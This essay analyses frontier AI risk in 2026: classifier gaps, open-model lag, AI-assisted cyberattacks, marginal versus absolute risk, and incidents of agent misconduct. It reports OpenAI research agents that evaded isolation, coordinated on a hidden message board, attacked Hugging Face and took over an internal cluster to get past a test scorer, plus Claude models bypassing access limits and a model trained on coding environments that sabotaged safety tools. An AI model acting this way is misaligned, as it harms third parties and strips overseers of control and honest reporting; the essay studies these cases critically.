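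Anthropic concluded more broadly that other gaps it doesn't know about are now more likely. It had already learned of another on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access without biology classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this gap only through a tip, and closed it within hours.

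### How robust the protections are now

Anthropic says much more about attempts to break through its classifiers than about ways around them. According to Mowshowitz, the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. This suggests that a skilled search still turns up weaknesses, and Mowshowitz doubts that the institute is close to the limit of what somebody could find.

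Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's view that brief access is of little use, because a team that lacks one piece of knowledge might need only one good answer. This objection seems strongest for the well-resourced teams that the expert threshold covers. A novice probably lacks many things and would have to keep using the model, which would give the monitors more chances to notice.

Monitoring over time appears to help. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because a series of requests can reveal a plan that no single request does. The company says it caught several attacks on customers' systems only by examining many requests together.

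Some vetted customers run agents that are exempt from the biology classifiers, and an attacker might try to hijack one. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get serious help this way. Hijacked agents would also provide free computing, so criminals already have a strong financial reason to find a reliable method, and apparently none has succeeded on a large scale. This is a good argument that there is no large illegal trade in hijacked agents, but a weaker argument that one determined group couldn't succeed, because it would need only a single agent and wouldn't advertise its success.

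Stronger classifiers also block more legitimate work. The classifier on Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology at launch, and Anthropic has since retrained it to let through more harmless questions. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests, so some may get through. But a classifier that biologists can't work with would probably not stay in use for long.

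None of these measures helps if somebody steals the weights. Anthropic's security does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that exploit unknown flaws, and Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. For a state that stole the weights, *s* would be 100%.

### Open models start a clock

Anyone can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and run it where no company can monitor its use. Safeguards on such a model may deter casual users but will hardly slow a serious attacker. When a closed model crosses a threshold, its developer's safeguards can therefore keep that capability from attackers only until about the time an open-weight model crosses the same threshold.

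The latest estimates put open models months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). If that lag holds, by about March or April 2027 open models will reach the cyber abilities that Astra had in September 2026.

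Neither estimate is about biology, but if the lag there is similar, open models caught up with Claude Opus 4 around the end of 2025. In that case, the ASL-3 safeguards no longer keep Opus 4's level of help from anyone who can run an open model. They still restrict access to whatever Anthropic's newer models can do beyond that.

The lag could also shrink through distillation, in which developers train their models on the answers of a better one. Some do this with Claude, against Anthropic's rules. Anthropic has started to paraphrase parts of what its models write while they work, to make the text less useful for training. In its own trials, paraphrasing clearly reduced what a copying model gained in coding and cyberattacks, but the results in biology were mixed.

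A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, argues that abilities like those of Mythos are likely to spread, so containing a single model won't be enough. That is a fair point about the long run, but a few months' delay is still useful if defenders use the time. SecureBio says Anthropic's early release of Mythos to selected companies and agencies gave them time to find and repair weaknesses, but adds that this worked only because one company chose to do it.

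### The attacks of autumn 2026

The best evidence of actual harm comes from cybersecurity. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC found that attackers had used software built for legitimate security testing, in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses, against real organisations. These tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

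The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the tools exploited were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The tools were also easy for defenders to detect because they generated so much network activity, though future versions may generate less.

On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It said attackers had been running such campaigns against critical infrastructure, governments and police forces around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI named no victims or culprits. Earlier that week, the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded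 to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools.

The agencies agree that these attacks are increasing, but they give no totals. Some of the rise may come from criminals who would have attacked anyway and have switched to better tools. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that on 3 November British officials could not yet see exploitation rising in step with the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise. The increase may have taken time to show up in reports, or the two statements may be based on different measures. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients*, reports that some firms blame AI for more work than they can handle, but others disagree.

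It is unclear whether this harm came from models past a threshold. The NCSC pointed to cheap open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Open models were months behind the best closed ones, but the NCSC did not say which commercial models the resellers were selling access to.

Anthropic's misuse report is consistent with this. Attackers in its cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it credits partly to their safeguards. But attackers also had less opportunity to misuse those models, because Fable had been on sale for only a few months when the period covered by the report ended, and Mythos was never open to the public. Anthropic also can't see what people do with other companies' models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya suggests in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites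 the attacker risk model* that the most capable attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

Weaker models were enough to cause damage. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations with tools that agents rebuilt whenever security software detected them.

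These attacks look more like OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity than its Critical level. A cheap agent that runs nonstop makes large-scale attacks easier even if it finds nothing new, and the NCSC had not seen attackers use these tools to exploit unknown flaws. The rise in attacks therefore gives little evidence about how dangerous Astra is. Most of the rise probably comes from a modest *u*, a very large *N* and few effective safeguards.

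Attacks are also unlikely to stay this way. On 1 December, after Astra and its successor had broken into the AI Security Institute's best-designed test network, the NCSC published a new warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It responds to what the best models could do in a test, whereas the November post describes what criminals were doing. If open models match the best models after the usual delay, criminals may have similar abilities within a year.

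### Marginal risk

A developer deciding whether to release a model can ask how much danger the model would add beyond that posed by existing models. This is the model's marginal risk. Google's argument for releasing a model when an equally capable, less protected one is already public depends on this measure, which is sensible for a single decision by a single company.

This way of counting becomes a problem when every company uses it. As an invented example, suppose that five developers offer equally capable models, and that an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards on each one, independently of the others. An attacker who tries all five has a 97% chance of getting help from at least one. If one developer withdraws its model, the chance falls only to 94%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds about three percentage points, so none has much reason to act. But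 if all five developers cut the attacker's chance on each model to 2%, an attacker who tried every model would succeed only about 10% of the time.

Marginal risk can also fall without anyone becoming safer. The first model past a threshold has no comparable alternative, so its marginal risk is all of the new danger. When a competitor releases a similar model, the marginal risk of each drops sharply, although attackers now have two models to choose from.

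The calculation also treats the other models as given, even though a leading developer helps to create them. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its work speeds up others in several ways, including through distillation, the spread of its research and the investment that its success attracts. If a company releases a model, rivals catch up, and the company then cites those rivals as a reason to relax its safeguards, it is citing a situation it helped create.

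Anthropic tries to deal with this by reporting both the marginal risk of its own systems and what it calls absolute risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the example, the absolute figure would be the 97%, and it would show that 50% safeguards are inadequate no matter what other developers do. Absolute risk is the better standard for judging a company's practices, though marginal risk is more useful for estimating what one company can prevent alone. But even if it reports both, a developer that fears losing customers to less careful rivals will be tempted to act on the marginal assessment.

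### Can defences set the pace?

Safeguards on closed models don't affect people who use open ones, but better defences lower *q* in the formula by making attacks harder, whichever model the attacker uses.

This is a strong argument for the approach of Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, but they think the speed at which its effects arrive will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and call for institutional reform.

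The autumn attacks partly support them. If good practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, the damage depended at least as much on the victims' defences as on the attackers' models. Defenders are using AI too. By early November, large software companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how organisations can also use AI to strengthen their systems, detect intruders and respond automatically.

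But slow institutions can also increase the risk. A repair protects only those who install it, and the NCSC attributes the growing danger to organisations tolerating known weaknesses for far too long. A company may need months to replace an old system, while a small criminal group can start using a new tool the same afternoon. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an NCSC official, said in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Automated defences are still too immature to rely on. If defences improve only as fast as human organisations can act, attackers may get most of the early benefit.

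Biology is a harder case for the resilience argument. Software makers can send a repair to millions of machines at once, but people must develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine while the disease spreads. SecureBio stresses that biological threats copy themselves and favour the attacker. A company hit by an ordinary cyberattack can often disconnect its machines and restore its data, whereas an outbreak can keep growing after the attacker has stopped.

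Biology does give defenders more chances to intervene before an attack. Because an attacker needs physical materials, suppliers can check customers and screen orders for dangerous DNA. These checks lower *q* whichever model the attacker uses, including open ones. But SecureBio warns that models are also getting better at evading DNA-order screening, so the same progress that raises *u* could raise *q*.

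Defenders also get less practice in biology than in cybersecurity. The NCSC can learn from a steady stream of small attacks and tell organisations what to repair before a worse one comes. The first successful attack with a pandemic weapon might be catastrophic. Governments would have to pay for stockpiles, screening and faster vaccine production without the minor incidents that usually persuade people to spend the money. Mowshowitz doubts that even COVID-19 persuaded them.

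## Whether current models are dangers themselves or stand-ins for later ones

Many of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 probably didn't need the best models, and nobody is known to have used a model past a threshold to cause harm on the scale the thresholds describe. Yet developers put great effort into protecting and studying their newest models. They may treat a model as a stand-in, studying it because what they learn should hold for a later, more dangerous one. Or they may treat it as a direct object of concern, meaning it could itself cause or enable the severe harm.

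The same model can be both a danger and a stand-in for later models, depending on the harm. GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit unknown software flaws, so it is a direct concern for cyberattacks. It probably couldn't escape human control permanently, but researchers can study how it treats restrictions to predict what a model that could escape would do.

A model studied as a stand-in for later ones has to resemble them in whatever respect the researchers are studying, and ideally is harmless, but a model that is itself a concern needs safeguards even if no later model resembles it.

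### The case for studying frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why a company that worries about advanced AI would build it. Large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes in sudden and unpredictable ways, so research on small models may not carry over. Anthropic gave four more specific reasons to work with the largest models:

- Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
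- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from written principles, and another is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge an answer.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because the methods will have to work on later models.
- If later models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of this, and Anthropic expected that only large models could provide it.

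All four reasons are about preparing for later models, and most of them would apply even if the model under study were harmless.

This argument has held up fairly well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found a way to contact one another and organised a joint attack, which the models of 2023 could hardly have done. But a frontier model can be a misleading stand-in. *Core views* warns that until very powerful systems exist, the world might look much the same whether AI safety is easy or essentially unsolvable. If it is unsolvable, good behaviour from today's models would not show that later ones will be safe.

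### An argument that doesn't depend on later models

The declarations that developers have made since May 2025 support a newer argument:

1. Some current models have crossed dangerous-capability thresholds.
2. These thresholds track severe harm, so a model past one could enable such harm if nothing prevented it.
3. A model that could enable severe harm if its safeguards failed is itself a proper object of concern.
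4. Therefore, some current models are themselves proper objects of concern.

Many of the declarations were precautionary. For biology, where the models' practical help is still unproven, the conclusion should therefore be that some models *may* themselves be a concern. But the argument needs only one model that is, and OpenAI based its finding about Astra's cyber abilities on working exploits.

The link between thresholds and severe harm is easier to dispute. Developers based the thresholds on hypothetical pathways to harm, and no attacker is known to have completed one with a model's help. Meanwhile, weaker models have done real damage. But the thresholds are for rare and very large harms, so a few months without such a harm, while safeguards were mostly on, is weak evidence that the pathways are wrong.

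The objection does succeed against the threshold for AI research. A model that speeds up research could cause later dangers, so it is neither a stand-in for later models nor a danger itself in the sense used here. The newer argument therefore applies only to biology and cybersecurity.

Calling a model an object of concern means that somebody should check its safeguards and prepare for their failure, even if a disaster is unlikely. People inspect dams, which could flood a town if they broke, even in years when nothing goes wrong. The third premise would prove too much if it covered every imaginable failure, because almost any powerful technology could cause a disaster without its protections. The failure has to be a realistic possibility, and with AI it is. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for its contractors for eleven months before the company noticed.

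An open model with the same abilities would make one company's safeguards matter less. But it would also be a current model, so its existence wouldn't support the view that today's models are only stand-ins for later ones.

### Four cases

After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had led the attack. While the quarantine holds, nobody can misuse the model and it can't act on its own. It is still a concern because somebody might steal it or OpenAI might start it again. It is also a very good stand-in for later models, because OpenAI could go back through a training run that contributed to it and see attempts to probe its surroundings become more common. But an unreleased model isn't necessarily contained. OpenAI never intended this one for the public, and it did its damage from inside the company.

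Crossing a threshold is enough to make a model a direct concern, but a model below every threshold can also be one if its developer releases it without safeguards, because many people can use it for smaller attacks. Such a model is a poor stand-in for frontier agents if it can't sustain long projects, though anyone can examine its weights. Models without safeguards are also becoming more capable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match what OpenAI's own models could do in July.

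A small model that researchers train to misbehave, and that is too weak to hurt anyone, is purely a stand-in. It can help test whether a monitor detects lies, but if the researchers taught it to lie, it can't show whether models learn to lie by themselves. An experiment is more informative when the misconduct appears without direct training. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental model that Anthropic trained on real coding environments from Claude's development. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do so. Anthropic's November 2025 paper links this behavior to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend.

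Researchers can also use experiments like this to learn about models already in use. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic cites its experience with deliberately adversarial training as a reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" to have gone unnoticed in its current models.

A frontier agent working inside a laboratory is both a danger itself and a stand-in for later models. It may have access to code, computing power and other models, and the safeguards on the public product may not apply to it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk that agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026*, a summary of that work, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive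 and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment but not to make it highly robust.

According to the same summary, the monitors caught more than 80% of attempts in artificial scenarios. If a company had an 80% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would have about a two-thirds chance of missing at least one of five. But the attempts it caught would probably alert it, so a minimal deployment might not last.

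### In someone's hands or by its own conduct

OpenAI designed Astra's safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. These dangers require different evidence. A model is dangerous through misuse if it has the ability to help someone who intends harm. To be dangerous on its own, a model must also have some tendency to overstep its instructions and an opportunity to do so.

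The biology thresholds are almost entirely about misuse, since they mostly describe what a model can help a person do. The Critical cyber threshold is more relevant to the model's own conduct, because it requires the model to work without human guidance. But people chose the goal in the tests for this threshold, so the results showed that Astra can carry out an attack but did not show that it would start one against its developer's wishes.

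A high capability score is good evidence of how severe a model's misconduct could be, but not of how likely it is. Judging the likelihood requires looking at what models have done when nobody asked them to cause harm.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in environments where agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Some agents found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it. Staff saw signs of this in late May, but those who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't understand how far it had gone. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted OpenAI's cyber tests.

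One of these tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some of those may have no solution. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got into dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. Agents then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert exposed the activity on 19 July, eleven days after the new board appeared.

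The agents already knew how to produce the hidden answers without solving the tasks. But they had read about the test and concluded that its scorer would check how they got each answer, so they looked for ways to get past that check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

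The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as unauthorised or unethical, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. Some refused, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained commands disguised as other commands, although these were small tests.

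The attack is strong evidence that current models can be dangerous through their own actions, because nobody wanted or directed it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because OpenAI had told the agents to exploit software, given some of them apparently impossible tasks and run them with reduced safeguards. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT product reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

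A hundredfold cut would have turned 700 attackers into seven if each agent had decided independently, but the agents influenced one another. The cut might have prevented the board from forming, or one persistent agent might have started it anyway and drawn in others. Testing agents individually can't show which of these would have happened.

The harm was far below what OpenAI defines as severe. Still, the model that led the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. Anyone waiting for that designation would have missed what OpenAI calls a "warning shot". The company says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

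The three outside investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and mostly studied one week, which didn't include the later attack on the company's own network. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, apart from what they describe, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they had more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which are much better evidence than a company's summary.

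### Anthropic's incidents

Claude models have also broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which an evaluation partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic considers the misconduct narrow. Each case involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise, hid nothing, and in some cases tried to stop. If a model attacks a real computer because it was told the computer was simulated, the mistake reveals little about its aims. But the false information can't be the whole explanation, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm.

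The unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's security challenge point to the same conclusion. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, although its usual cyber safeguards were off.

Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as the four with the evaluation partner, so such break-ins are unlikely to be common. There could still be a few more, because the search relied on automated filters and an earlier search had missed one of the four cases.

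In October, Anthropic disclosed a larger group of minor cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report describes Claude using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world effects and rated the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

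METR (2026) grades agents' misconduct by how far they knowingly exceed their limits and by how deceptive they are. The October cases would probably score much lower on both than the Hugging Face attack, and dodging a website's fee is not a good reason to treat an agent as a potential mass murderer. But the cases included internal use as well as evaluations, which makes it harder to dismiss misconduct as something that happens only when testers ask a model to hack. They are most useful as evidence about later models, because the habit of working around a restriction could do much more damage in a more capable agent with greater access.

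### Is such a model still a stand-in for takeover?

In a takeover, AI systems would gain control that people couldn't reverse. Developers' estimates of the risk from misaligned models are low but have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company has raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

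METR reviewed the August rating, which covered Anthropic's models as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

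The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and couldn't check for themselves whether the models were as limited as Anthropic believed. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.

The reasoning behind a "low" risk assessment matters more than the label. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it is wrong. If this argument depends mainly on the models' limited ability, it will get weaker with each more capable model, because the company is trying to remove those limits.

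For takeover, then, current models are still mainly stand-ins for later ones, though they are good stand-ins in some respects. The July agents shared discoveries, divided up work and gained control of part of their developer's network. An agent trying to stay hidden would need similar skills. It might then tamper with the monitors, recruit newer models and gain influence as the company handed over more of its work to AI.

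The resemblance is much weaker in motives. The July agents were trying to get a good score on a test. Some were extremely persistent, but they obstructed one another's work, and earlier activity of the same kind had caused an outage that drew attention. Their attempts to falsify records targeted an automated scorer, not people. Nobody has shown that they had a lasting goal of gaining control, and a takeover would probably require agents to keep pursuing some goal after their assigned tasks ended.

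Real incidents can make takeover risk easier to study. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic describes case studies of misbehaving agents as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they can measure how often other agents do the same and build safeguards against it.

A current model becomes a less useful stand-in for later ones when developers change their training in response to what they learn from it. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stop safely when a task is impossible. If the next model never sets up a message board, it may have learned to respect its limits, or it may have learned to avoid the behaviour that OpenAI monitors. Researchers couldn't tell which from July's transcripts and would have to test the new model too.

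### Does direct concern justify building new models?

If a model could enable severe harm, testing an older model in its place isn't enough. GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't break into the AI Security Institute's best-designed test network, and anyone who judged Astra by that result would have badly underestimated it. Concern that current models are themselves dangerous is therefore a strong reason to let qualified people test the newest ones, including those that a company uses only internally.

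The danger a model poses is a much weaker reason to build it than to study it once it exists. A developer that wants to build a dangerous model to study its danger could avoid both the danger and the need for the study by not building it. Similarly, a laboratory can justify keeping an existing virus to develop a vaccine, but to justify making a more dangerous one, it would have to show that the knowledge is worth the added chance of an outbreak.

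The older argument for building frontier models partly avoided this objection, because it treated the models under study as safer than those to come. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic must do to succeed at AI safety, likewise ties the company's safety work to its "access to frontier technology". Anthropic still makes a similar argument. According to Mowshowitz, its August 2026 risk report includes a section on the benefits of operating as a frontier company. But as current models themselves become a concern, the research they make possible has to outweigh a greater danger than it did when Anthropic first made the argument.

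Developers can reply that somebody else will build such models anyway. This is often plausible, since rivals and open models are only months behind, but it also makes building one first less valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building a model six months before any rival adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and that studying it would cut the later risk by 0.5 points. If researchers could learn four fifths of the same lessons from the rival's model, the head start reduces the later risk by only 0.1 points, which is less than the danger it adds.

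If no rival would build such a model, the developer can't cite competition as a reason to build it. The later dangers its research guards against would then come mostly from its own future models, which it could also choose not to build.

This reasoning assumes that the rival would give researchers access and publish what they found. A careful developer could have good reason to go first if its main competitor would hide incidents or release a model with poor safeguards. It might also use its lead to help defenders repair software. These are better arguments than the need for study alone, but they are much weaker if the developer keeps its evidence secret and releases its model as soon as it can.

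Another reply is that a developer can build a model and keep it contained until researchers understand it. The July incident shows how difficult that can be. OpenAI now acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol can use tools, and estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the monitored inference. Such containment can make research safer, but the developer has to build and test it before it is needed.

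Slowing down is a compromise between building and refusing to build. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some training or releases, but that "neither is stopping". A pause is useful if the company uses it to study the models it already has. Wijk and colleagues learned a great deal in six days from transcripts of existing models, so a lack of new models doesn't always hold safety research back.

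Anthropic wrote in 2023 that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on outdated systems. It also said that if AI safety proved essentially unsolvable, people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI, and that the company should act as though safety might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, so under that standard the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to build the next model.
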